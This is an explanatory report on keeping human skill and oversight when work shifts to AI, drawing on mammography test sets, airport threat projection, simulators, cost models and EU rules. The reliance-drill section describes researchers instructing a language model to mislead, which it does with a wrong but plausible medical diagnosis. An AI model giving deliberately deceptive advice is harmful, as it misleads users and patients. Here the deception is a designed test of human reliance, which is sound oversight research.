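Breast screening has the most developed system of test cases. Everyone who reads mammograms for the UK's national screening programme must take part in PERFORMS (Personal Performance in Mammographic Screening), which has run for more than 30 years. Readers examine sets of 60 difficult cases at their usual workstations. Afterwards, they can compare each decision with the known outcome and an expert panel's opinion. The organisers flag readers who score far below their colleagues and may suggest changes or further training.

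The right decision on a test case can differ from the one its outcome suggests. Michalopoulou, Pugalenthi and colleagues (2023), in *A comparison of breast screening performance based on a standardised test*, describe eight test sets in which the right decision for 270 breasts was to recall the woman for more tests. Twenty-nine of these breasts had no cancer, but their mammograms looked too suspicious to ignore. Insurers would need to mark their test cases the same way, since paying a claim can be the right decision on the evidence even if the claim later proves false.

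Australia's similar programme, BREAST, typically uses sets of 60 cases, about 20 of them cancers. In live work, at England's detection rate of 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women, a reader would need to read about 2,600 mammograms to find 20. For the same reason, *Look how far we have come*, a review of BREAST, notes that it can take several years of clinical records to judge how well someone reads.

Radiologists may not need a special venue for these tests. *Radiologist Self-training*, a study of 335 Australian radiologists, found no significant overall difference between test sets read at workshops and those read at the radiologists' own clinics.

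### Do test scores match live performance?

Researchers compared the PERFORMS test scores of 452 readers in England with their live screening records from 2013 to 2016. Readers who found more cancers in the test also tended to find more in live work, but the correlation was only 0.18. The correlation for the proportion of recalled cases that turned out to be cancer was 0.26. The 56 readers the scheme flagged found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women in live screening, while the others found 7.9.

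The correlations are weak partly because live records are unreliable. The study required at least 4,500 mammograms per reader over the three years. A reader with that many would find about 35 cancers, and the count could easily be six higher or lower by chance. A low test score is therefore a good reason to look more closely at a reader's work, but poor evidence by itself that the reader is missing cancers.

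People may also judge cases differently when no patient is waiting for the result. In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms they had read in the clinic, mixed with others that were new to them. They had performed significantly better in the clinic and differed less from each other there.

Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, found the opposite tendency among ten Australian readers, who generally scored higher in the test than in the clinic. Soh and colleagues suggest that clinic readers in earlier studies had extra help, such as additional images. But their study design favoured the test. In five of the ten sets, half the cancers were ones the same reader had missed in the clinic, which fixed the clinical score at about 50%. The other five sets contained fewer missed cancers. A reader who had missed a cancer through bad luck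 would probably do better on a second attempt, wherever it took place.

The experiment gives better evidence on consistency. Readers' test decisions agreed with their clinical decisions at 0.72 or 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost as closely as two readings of the same test agreed with each other (0.77). Agreement was lowest, at 0.69, when the researchers withheld each woman's earlier mammograms. A claims exercise that left out the customer's previous claims might lose accuracy in the same way.

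### Do test sets maintain skill?

Qenam, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection*, followed 41 Australian readers from two years before their first BREAST test to two years after it. The median detection rate rose from 55.2 to 61.6 cancers per 10,000 women, an increase that could be due to chance. Twenty-eight readers improved and 13 got worse.

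The study had no comparison group. The readers who improved had mostly started with low detection rates, and those who got worse had started with high ones, a pattern luck alone would produce. Qenam and colleagues cite earlier work by their team in which test-takers improved relative to colleagues who had not taken the tests. One member of the team is on the board of a company that provides medical imaging education.

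These readers also had plenty of live practice, reading a median of about 3,800 mammograms a year. Readers in England must read 5,000. That volume may matter, because Yee's *Reading volume affects mammography performance* reports Australian research suggesting that radiologists who read fewer than 1,000 a year may be less accurate. The studies therefore show that test sets work alongside live reading, but not whether 60 cases once or twice a year would maintain the skill of someone who did no live reading.

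The pandemic came closest to testing whether test cases can keep readers in practice. Routine breast screening in the UK stopped for about three months in 2020, and the number of women screened in England fell by 44% over the year, but the PERFORMS test sets continued. Readers recalled 94.9% of the cancers in the 2020 set, the highest figure for any set between 2015 and 2022. However, they correctly cleared only 78.9% of the breasts that needed no further tests. The gap between the two figures was 16 percentage points, compared with 2 to 8 points in the other years.

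Michalopoulou and colleagues think the lack of live work made readers too quick to recall women. If so, the readers could still see cancers but had lost some of their sense of how suspicious a mammogram should look before recalling a woman. The evidence is weak because the cases change every year. Readers' rate of correct clearances was equally low on the 2019 set, which they took before the pandemic. The 2020 set may have combined obvious cancers with confusing healthy breasts.

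### Why people miss rare targets

How suspicious a reader should be of a mammogram depends partly on how common cancer is in the group being screened. Suppose a shadow is ten times as likely to appear when a woman has cancer as when she does not. If half the women in a group have cancer, a woman with this shadow has a 91% chance of having it. If only 1 in 100 has cancer, her chance is 9%. Readers therefore have good reason to want stronger evidence when cancer is rare, but they will then miss a larger share of the cancers. People also tend to stop searching sooner when they rarely find anything.

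In experiments, people miss far more targets when targets are rare. They missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, looked for the same effect in a working hospital. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary workload of 14 radiologists, slowly enough to keep cancers at about 1% of all cases. None of the radiologists reported recognising a planted case. The group missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 cases in a single laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12%. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers that the group had missed in the clinic.

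The setting and the proportion of cancers had both changed, so the rarity of cancers may not explain the whole difference. Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists should, if anything, have tried harder when they believed the patients were real.

A test set rich in cancers therefore measures how well readers find cancer when they expect it. It gives them far more practice per hour at recognising cancer than live work does, but their scores may overstate how many cancers they find in live work, and the practice could teach them to recall too many women. A set with a realistic cancer rate of 1% would need 2,000 cases to include 20 cancers. Planting test cases in live work solves these problems, but it is possible only where people still review cases routinely.

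Attempts to get the benefits of frequent targets without the drawbacks have had mixed results. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) had volunteers without medical training search images for faint shapes that resembled tumours. When the researchers added extra targets, raising the share of images that contained one from 4% to 44%, people found more of the original targets but also raised more false alarms. They did not become clearly better at telling targets from non-targets, and Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

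They also describe experiments with short bursts of images, half of which contained a target, followed by immediate feedback. These bursts improved accuracy among professional baggage screeners and people who check cell samples for cervical cancer. The effect wears off within a few dozen images, so a burst would be more useful as a warm-up on the morning of an AI outage than as an exercise months earlier.

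Test sets can also be aimed at reducing false alarms. In October 2021 PERFORMS offered an optional set designed to help readers recognise features that do not need further tests. Chen, James and colleagues (2023), in *Symposium Mammographicum 2023*, report that the recall rate in PERFORMS rounds was significantly lower after this set than before it.

The right mix of cases for a claims exercise depends on what the office wants to practise. Handlers who take over when an AI system fails will see every incoming claim, and most will probably be honest, so an exercise in unaided work should eventually use that mix. When handlers instead review the AI's decisions, they are looking for its mistakes. If the system is wrong once in 500 claims, a practice set in which half its decisions are wrong is a poor test of whether handlers would notice a mistake on an ordinary day.

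### False threats in airport baggage

Airports routinely plant test cases in live work. In threat image projection, the X-ray system adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. If the security officer presses a button to report a threat, the system immediately shows whether the threat was planted. If it was, the officer checks the bag again without the added image. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) report in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that EU rules require officers who detect too few planted threats to do extra training and pass a test before they return to screening.

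These scores predict how well officers find real objects. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted threats seen by 728 officers at a European airport over four years. In nearly 1,200 tests, the airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items, and officers caught 79% of the items. An officer who scored one standard deviation higher than another on planted threats had almost 50% higher odds of catching a real item.

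It is harder to tell whether the planted threats improve anyone's skill. The average detection rate rose over the four years to about 90%, but officers may have come to recognise the stored images, since the airport was required to replace only a small share of them each year. Training and recruitment could also have contributed. In an early US test plan, Maguire and Dunn asked whether the technique improves and maintains detection. Answering that would require a comparison group that saw no planted threats, which the European data lack.

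In the airport data, Buser and colleagues found that about 100 planted threats per officer gave a rough measure of performance, good enough for comparing groups. Decisions about individuals, such as sending someone for retraining, needed more than 200 on average. The system added threats to 2.9% of bags, so an officer would have to screen about 7,400 bags to see that many. A claims handler who reviewed 50 claims a day, with mistakes planted at the same rate, would take about seven months to see as many.

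Planted cases also have to look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 officers to rate 600 of the combined images, and estimated that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for images with the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% for those with the threat in a bag. Officers who learn to spot such flaws may get better at finding planted threats without getting better at finding real ones.

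Security officers also practise away from the checkpoint. International rules require recurrent computer-based training, and *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* cites several studies that found it necessary for maintaining good detection. Officers at two airports trained for about 20 minutes a week. At first they were much worse at detecting homemade bombs than guns, but after several months they were about equally good at both. Like the mammogram readers, these officers also did live work.

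### Planting mistakes in AI advice

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar test for people who use AI advice. In a reliance drill, an investigator secretly makes the advice worse, either by editing it or by instructing the AI to mislead, and checks whether the user follows it. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, usually gave the right answer to a medical question about an abnormal heart sound. When Hunter and colleagues told it to mislead, it gave a wrong diagnosis with a short, plausible explanation.

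Their main example is a doctor who uses AI to draft emails to patients. About one draft in a thousand would contain a small but important medical error. If the doctor tried to send that draft, the software would block it and the investigator would flag the doctor as possibly relying too much on the AI.

They suggest several safeguards:

- Investigators decide beforehand what kind of mistake to plant, and whether they could stop the drill before it harmed anyone.
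- Managers time drills to avoid emergencies, and some staff can suspend them.
- Where a mistake could be catastrophic, as in the control of nuclear weapons, drills take place only in a separate training environment.
- Afterwards, investigators check for harm and explain the drill to the people involved.
- People who fail get a warning first, and a training course only if they keep failing.

Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that drills could make staff anxious about being tricked. Staff might also start rejecting good advice or switch to AI tools that their employer does not monitor. Making a drill safer usually makes it less realistic.

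Test cases can also be too rare to judge individual doctors. A doctor who sent 20 AI-drafted emails a day would meet a planted error about once every 50 working days. At that rate, it would take more than 40 years to reach the 200 test cases that Buser and colleagues found necessary for judging one officer. The drills could still show whether the hospital's doctors, as a group, check their emails.

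The paper outlines a trial but reports no results. About 150 medical students would answer difficult questions without AI, with AI, or with AI and one or two drills followed by feedback. The researchers would see whether the drills made students less likely to follow bad advice, and whether the drills also made them ignore good advice.

Hunter and colleagues compare their idea to phishing simulations, in which companies send staff fake scam emails. Research on these simulations gives some reason for caution. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2022) tested them on more than 14,000 employees of one company over 15 months. They found that showing training material to people who fell for a fake email did not make them less likely to fall for later ones, and may have made them more likely to.

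Even a successful reliance drill tests only whether someone notices bad advice. Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as following advice on a problem that the person would have solved better alone, but the drill does not measure what the person would have done alone. Finding that out requires a second exercise, with similar cases and no AI:

| | Decides well without the AI | Decides badly without the AI |
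|---|---|---|
| Rejects the planted mistake | Alert and able to take over | Alert, but not ready to take over |
| Accepts the planted mistake | Relies too much on the AI | May lack the skill to spot the mistake |

A handler could pass every reliance drill by noticing that an AI summary contradicts the policy, yet be unable to assess a claim from the original documents. That handler needs practice assessing claims from those documents, and warnings about paying attention would not help.

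### Simulator practice for doctors who use AI

After a 2025 colonoscopy study raised the possibility that doctors lose skill when they work with AI, some doctors proposed regular simulator sessions without AI. A simulator suits colonoscopy because the doctor has to steer the camera as well as recognise growths. For people who only interpret images, stored cases can provide much of the same practice more simply.

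There is good evidence that simulators help people learn medical skills. McGaghie and colleagues (2011) pooled 14 studies that compared ordinary clinical training with simulation combined with deliberate practice (repeating a well-defined task, getting feedback and working on weaknesses). The simulation training produced clearly better results, with an average effect of 0.71 on a correlation scale, where 0 means no difference. The skills included keyhole surgery and inserting a tube into a large vein.

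But the analysis was about acquiring skills, mostly among trainees. It did not address whether experienced doctors could keep a skill through simulation while AI did more of their daily work. They may need less practice than beginners, or a different kind, aimed at subtle cases that the AI now usually catches.

### Practice cases generated by AI

AI can also write the practice cases. An insurer could ask a language model for hundreds of claims from an imaginary cyclone, without using any real customer's details. The claims could include kinds of fraud that are rare in the insurer's records. The insurer would know the intended answers because it would specify which claims should be false and why.

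However, the model might not follow those specifications perfectly. It could add an inconsistency to a claim that was supposed to be honest, and the exercise would mark a careful handler wrong for spotting it. The generated false claims could also share a style that gives them away, much as some planted airport threats look artificial. If the same model both reviews real claims and writes the practice ones, it may leave out the frauds it fails to recognise.

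In a small trial, Brügge and colleagues (2024) had 21 medical students practise interviewing patients played by a language model, and randomly chose some of them to receive AI-generated feedback as well. The students who got feedback scored higher on clinical decision-making. Because both groups practised with the simulated patients, the trial didn't test whether that practice itself helped. The participants were also students learning a skill, so the trial didn't test whether this kind of practice helps doctors keep one.

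An insurer could check whether its generated claims are realistic by mixing them with real ones and asking experienced handlers to pick out the fakes. It should also keep some real claims with well-established answers out of the practice material. Handlers trained on generated claims could then decide those real ones unaided, which would show whether they had learned to judge claims or only to recognise generated ones.

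## What do exercises cost compared with live review, and who keeps paying for them?

A claims office can build exercises from files it already has, so it spends mainly on staff time. Airlines and nuclear plants also need expensive equipment. A full-flight simulator for a large airliner costs roughly $10 million to $15 million, and a training centre costs far more. Spring Airlines, a Chinese carrier, put 800 million yuan ($111 million) into its own training base in 2014, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Spring Airlines receives first domestically-made A320 flight simulator* (2025).

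Heavy use lowers a simulator's hourly cost. Each simulator at Emirates' new training centre can provide 7,500 hours of training a year for up to 1,000 pilots, according to Dubai Media Office's *The new Emirates Crew Training Centre powers next gen aviation growth*. If such a simulator costs $15 million and lasts 15 years, the purchase price works out to $133 per hour of use, or $1,000 a year for each pilot. Instructors, maintenance and the pilots' pay are extra. Reaching 7,500 hours a year would require running the simulator for more than 20 hours a day, and at half that use the purchase price per hour would double.

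The FAA put the average cost of operating a US passenger airliner at $11,515 an hour in the year to June 2023, about half of which was the direct cost of operating the aircraft. A training flight without passengers is therefore far more expensive than a simulator session. But a pilot who switches off the autopilot on a scheduled flight adds almost nothing to the airline's costs, because the aircraft is flying anyway. A claims office cannot get practice this cheaply, because it must pay people to check claims that the AI could settle without them.

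Simulators also save time. The FAA considers them more cost-effective than aircraft because pilots can practise several scenarios in one session, according to *Flight Simulators* (2026) by GAO, the US government's audit office. Some training needs only a simpler machine, and about 27% of the simulators the FAA oversees are flight training devices, most of which don't need a motion system or a view outside.

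The FAA also has to check that simulators still match the aircraft. It oversaw 190 simulators with 23 staff in 1990, and 1,181 with 25 staff at the end of 2025. It has coped partly by allowing up to three years, instead of one, between evaluations of simulators with a good record. Two of the ten simulator owners that GAO interviewed thought the longer gaps could create safety problems.

A nuclear simulator serves far fewer people than an airline's, because it copies one plant's control room. If it also cost $15 million and lasted 15 years, a plant with 60 operators would pay about $16,700 a year for each of them. Staff time could easily cost more. If the operators work in six crews and one is always in training, the plant is paying ten people at any time who are not running the reactor.

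Outage exercises use systems a company already owns, but they take many people away from their work. Google's yearly event involves hundreds of staff over several days. If 300 people each spent three 8-hour days on it, the total would be 7,200 hours, or about four years of one person's work.

### The sums for a claims office

Suppose an insurer's AI decides 200,000 claims a year, and 40 employees divide the work of checking every decision. At six minutes per decision, they spend 20,000 hours a year on this. Four 8-hour exercise days a year would take the same employees 1,280 hours. Designing and marking each day's exercise might take another 150 hours, which brings the total to 1,880 hours.

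The table compares this plan with some alternatives, on the assumption that a claim takes 30 minutes without AI. All the inputs are invented.

| Plan | Staff hours a year | Practice per person each year |
|---|---|---|
| Check every AI decision | 20,000 | 5,000 quick checks |
| Check a random 10% of AI decisions | 2,000 | 500 quick checks |
| Four exercise days | 1,880 | 64 claims without AI |
| Twelve exercise days | 5,640 | 192 claims without AI |
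| Decide 20% of real claims without AI | 20,000 | 1,000 claims without AI |

Even monthly exercises take less than a third of the time needed to check every claim. But that comparison leaves out how checking affects customers. If the AI gets 1% of claims wrong, it makes 2,000 mistakes a year. Reviewers who catch 30% of them correct 600. If they also overturn 0.2% of the AI's correct decisions, they add 396 mistakes, so their 20,000 hours of work remove a net 204, or one for every 98 hours. That much work costs far more than a fridge full of spoiled food, though it might be worth paying for if a wrong decision could kill someone.

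Live review can also make decisions worse. If the reviewers overturn 0.4% of the correct decisions, they add 792 mistakes, more than they remove. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) cites a pooled analysis of experiments in which people working with AI often did worse than the better of the two alone, especially when the AI was stronger. An insurer should therefore measure the net effect of its reviewers before assuming that ending live review would lower quality. It would still need to check a sample of decisions afterwards to notice if the AI got worse.

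The comparison needs a larger correction for staffing. The 20,000 hours amount to about 12 full-time jobs, and the insurer saves that money only if it cuts the jobs or gives the people other useful work. If it cuts them, fewer people are available in an outage. About 3,850 claims arrive in an average week. Without AI, 40 people working full time could decide 3,200 of them, but 28 could decide only 2,240, even if exercises kept them all competent.

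If the insurer keeps all 40 people, ending review and starting quarterly exercises frees 18,120 hours a year. If their new work is worth as much as their wages, the insurer gains the full value of those hours. If it is worth half as much, the gain is equivalent to 9,060 hours, and if there is no other work for them, the insurer gains nothing. Complaints, disputed claims and fraud investigations would suit them well, because this work uses similar skills and much of it can wait a few days.

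### Exercises that cause harm

Some exercises have caused the kind of failure they were meant to prepare for. *Weathering the Unexpected* acknowledges that Google's tests have led to accidental outages and, in some cases, lost revenue. In March 1967, a Delta Air Lines crew training in a real DC-8 crashed in New Orleans while practising an approach with two engines throttled back, killing all six people on board and 13 on the ground.

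The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant on 26 April 1986 also happened during a test, though it was a test of equipment rather than a staff drill. Engineers wanted to know whether a turbine still spinning after its steam supply stopped could power the cooling pumps until the emergency diesel generators took over. The regional electricity controller delayed the test by about nine hours, which left it to the night shift. The reactor's power then fell almost to zero, and operators could raise it only to about 200 megawatts, although the test plan called for at least 700.

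They went ahead anyway, with the emergency cooling system switched off and most of the control rods withdrawn. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, a design flaw made the rods briefly strengthen the reaction they were supposed to stop. The power surged and the reactor exploded. About 30 workers and firefighters died within a few months.

Chernobyl therefore provides little evidence about whether staff drills are dangerous, but it shows why a live test needs firm conditions for cancelling it, because the operators continued after the reactor had left the planned range. It also shows that stopping a test may itself be unsafe. Netflix can end an experiment by letting a service answer requests again, but the Chernobyl operators had no equally safe way to end theirs.

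Companies can limit the harm with precautions like Google's reviews and reversal plans, or Netflix's automatic stopping points, though these take staff time. Another advantage of Google's event is that everyone who might be needed to contain a problem is available at the same time.

A claims office can avoid most of the danger by practising on stored claims. If it uses live claims, it can hold each decision until a second person has checked it, leave out customers in financial difficulty, and cancel the exercise when a storm is approaching. Staff can still pick up bad habits from stored claims, as American Airlines pilots may have done from the airline's simulator before the crash of flight 587.

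### Why a company might stop practising

A company that cancels an exercise saves money immediately and may not notice the loss of skill for years. Gan and Gan argue that letting skill lapse need not be careless, even if the company pays for all the harm its errors cause. In their model, a person and an automated checker each contribute evidence about whether a piece of work contains an error. With their numbers, the chance of detecting an error is:

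Φ(√(0.25 + human skill + checker's contribution) − 1.645)

The 0.25 stands for what people notice without special training. Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal bell curve, and 1.645 limits false alarms to 5% of sound work. The contribution is 2.25 for a weak checker and 16 for a strong one. Putting two levels of human skill into this formula shows how much the skill is worth in each situation:

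| Chance of detecting an error | Skill of 0.48 | Skill of 5.12 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak checker working | 53.2% | 86.8% |
| Strong checker working | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| No checker | 21.5% | 75.0% |

The extra skill raises detection by about 34 percentage points alongside a weak checker, but by less than one alongside a strong checker. A company that weighs the cost of practice against the harm from errors therefore settles at a skill level of 5.12 with the weak checker and 0.48 with the strong one. The company sees the strong checker's benefit every day, but sees the harm from lower skill only when the checker fails.

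The company with the strong checker still misses fewer errors over a long period, 8.8% against 15.0% with the weak one. During interruptions, however, it misses more, 41.3% against 23.0%. The long-run averages assume that the checker is unavailable about a fifth of the time. If the checker failed much less often, the company would have even less financial reason to practise.

A minimum standard for outages would change this at a modest cost. If the company with the strong checker always had to be able to detect at least half of all errors without it, its costs would rise by about 15% but would still be less than half those of a similar company with the weak checker. The strong checker saves enough to pay for the practice, but the company has no reason to spend the savings that way unless it is required to or cares about more than its average losses.

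Companies that do not pay for all the harm they cause have even less reason to practise. With a checker of intermediate strength, a company that bears the full harm can detect 50% of errors when the checker first fails, while one that bears only 30% can detect 23%. An insurer that wrongly refuses a claim is in a similar position if the customer never challenges the refusal.

Gan and Gan also give a general formula for the reserve of skill that a company needs when its checker fails:

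skill required ÷ (share of skill kept each period)^(periods until training counts − 1)

With a 10% loss each period and a four-period wait for training, the reserve is 1.372 times the skill required. In the detection example, finding half of all errors without a checker requires a skill of 2.46, so the company must start with about 3.37, enough to find 60% of errors on the first day. If training took eight periods to help, the company would need to start with more than twice the required skill.

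Training already under way reduces the reserve, as does any skill people regain by doing the work by hand during the outage. Staff departures increase it. All these figures come from a model with chosen parameters.

Singh and colleagues model a different problem, that employees can take their skills to another employer. In each of two periods, a company decides how much to involve its employees in work that the AI does better. Involving them lowers output now but builds skill for later. If employees cannot leave, the company involves its least skilled employees the most, because they have the most to learn and would otherwise be of little help when the AI fails.

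Employees who can leave prefer jobs that build valuable skills, so a company may give the most practice to its more skilled people, who have better prospects elsewhere. Competition for employees can encourage companies to provide practice when employees care strongly about learning. But Singh and colleagues find that if employees care only a little, companies provide less practice than they would if nobody could leave, because a rival may get the benefit. One company may provide the practice while an identical competitor hires from the same pool of workers.

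This suggests an insurer has less reason than a nuclear plant to pay for exercises voluntarily. Much of what an operator learns on a plant-referenced simulator applies only to one control room, whereas a good claims handler can work for any insurer.

The two models also differ in when a company needs human skill. Singh and colleagues assume that it needs that skill only when the AI fails, so a more reliable AI reduces the need for a fallback. Gan and Gan assume that people also help find errors while the checker is working, so a better checker can reduce practice even if it breaks down as often as before.

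A company could instead set a quota of work that people must do without AI. In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) simulated such quotas for an AI system about 90% as capable as a fully skilled person. On a scale from 0 to 1, human capability settled at 0.159 without a quota, 0.305 when people did 20% of tasks without AI, and 0.528 when they did 40%.

The 20% quota preserved 92% more capability than no quota, but it still left people with less than a third of full skill. In the hypothetical claims office, it would take 20,000 hours a year, as much as checking every AI decision. The office would recover some of those hours because people would be deciding claims that no longer needed the AI.

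These results come from simulations, not from observations of workplaces with quotas. Park and colleagues based the rate of skill loss in each field on a single before-and-after figure, or on a rough equivalent. For pilots, they treated a 38% failure rate on certain tasks as a 38% loss of ability, although the experiment had not tested the same pilots earlier in their careers. They describe their central prediction, that human skill collapses suddenly once AI passes a certain level, as a hypothesis.

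### Who would require exercises?

Airlines and nuclear plants keep paying for recurrent training partly because they are not allowed to operate without it. Such a rule also keeps competitors from undercutting a careful company by skipping the training. A similar rule for AI would most likely be in the European Union's AI Act, which has two articles on the people who oversee high-risk systems. High-risk systems include AI used for hiring or credit scoring and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products.

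The European Commission's *Article 14* is mainly about design. It requires companies to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for faults, and stay aware that they may rely on it too much. They must also be able to override its output and stop it safely.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a recency rule, a minimum amount of unaided practice or a regular test without the AI. A regulator could argue that someone who has not decided a case alone for three years is no longer competent, but the law does not specify how an employer should maintain or prove that competence.

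The requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet either. They start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026. The EU postponed them partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management for companies that supply AI systems.

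The same amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), weakened a separate duty to train staff. Employers previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough, but now they have to take measures to support that understanding. One reason the EU gave was the burden on smaller companies. Lawmakers who found a general training duty too heavy may be reluctant to add compulsory exercises.

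Many offices would fall outside the high-risk rules anyway. The Act lists pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance, but not handling claims for spoiled food. For insurers, the EU's digital resilience rules are a more promising route because they already require yearly tests of recovery plans. A regulator could ask insurers to run one of those tests without the AI.

Gan and Gan suggest adapting three parts of the American nuclear rules: a minimum volume of unaided checking, a regular unaided test, and supervised work for anyone who falls below the minimum. They would set the minimum by how many errors people must be able to find, not by hours. A claims handler who passed with little practice could then do less of it than one who kept failing. An office that relied on this approach would need large tests, because even 100 faulty cases and 100 sound ones give a result too imprecise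 to show a small decline.

### A second AI system as the fallback

An insurer might do better to spend the money on a second AI system. Unlike human reviewers, it does not lose skill between outages or leave for another employer. The insurer can test it daily on thousands of old claims, and it can take over within minutes and handle the claims from a storm without overtime. Gan and Gan accept that if another automated check provides enough evidence, the human reserve can be small or even zero.

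The main objection is that both systems may fail together. Suppose each is unavailable 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both will be down for about 53 minutes a year. If one in ten failures of the first system also takes out the second, both will be down for almost nine hours a year. The overlapping outages of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok in September 2026 show that systems from different companies can still fail together.

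Two working systems can also make the same mistake if they learned from similar data or if the insurer gave both the same out-of-date policy wording. The insurer can test for this by giving both systems claims with known errors. If each misses 5% of the errors and their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same error 0.25% of the time. If both miss the same error nearly 5% of the time, the second system adds almost no protection against wrong decisions, although it may still be useful in an outage.

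People can also make the same mistakes as the AI. Gan and Gan give the example of a human reviewer and a second model that rely on the same incorrect reference material. A claims handler who learned the job from AI summaries might repeat the system's errors even when working alone. The insurer should therefore give its staff the same test as the second system and compare which errors each misses.

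In some situations the insurer couldn't rely on either system, however good they were. A court or regulator might order it to stop using AI for certain decisions, or the two systems might disagree and someone would have to decide which was right. For those cases the insurer needs people who can assess a claim themselves, but perhaps only a small team.

For other failures, waiting may be the cheapest fallback. An insurer can delay a food claim for a day, or send more of the doubtful claims for later investigation. In Gan and Gan's example, allowing false alarms on 20% of sound work instead of 5% raises detection at the start of an outage from 21.5% to 50.6% with no extra skill, but four times as many honest customers have to wait.
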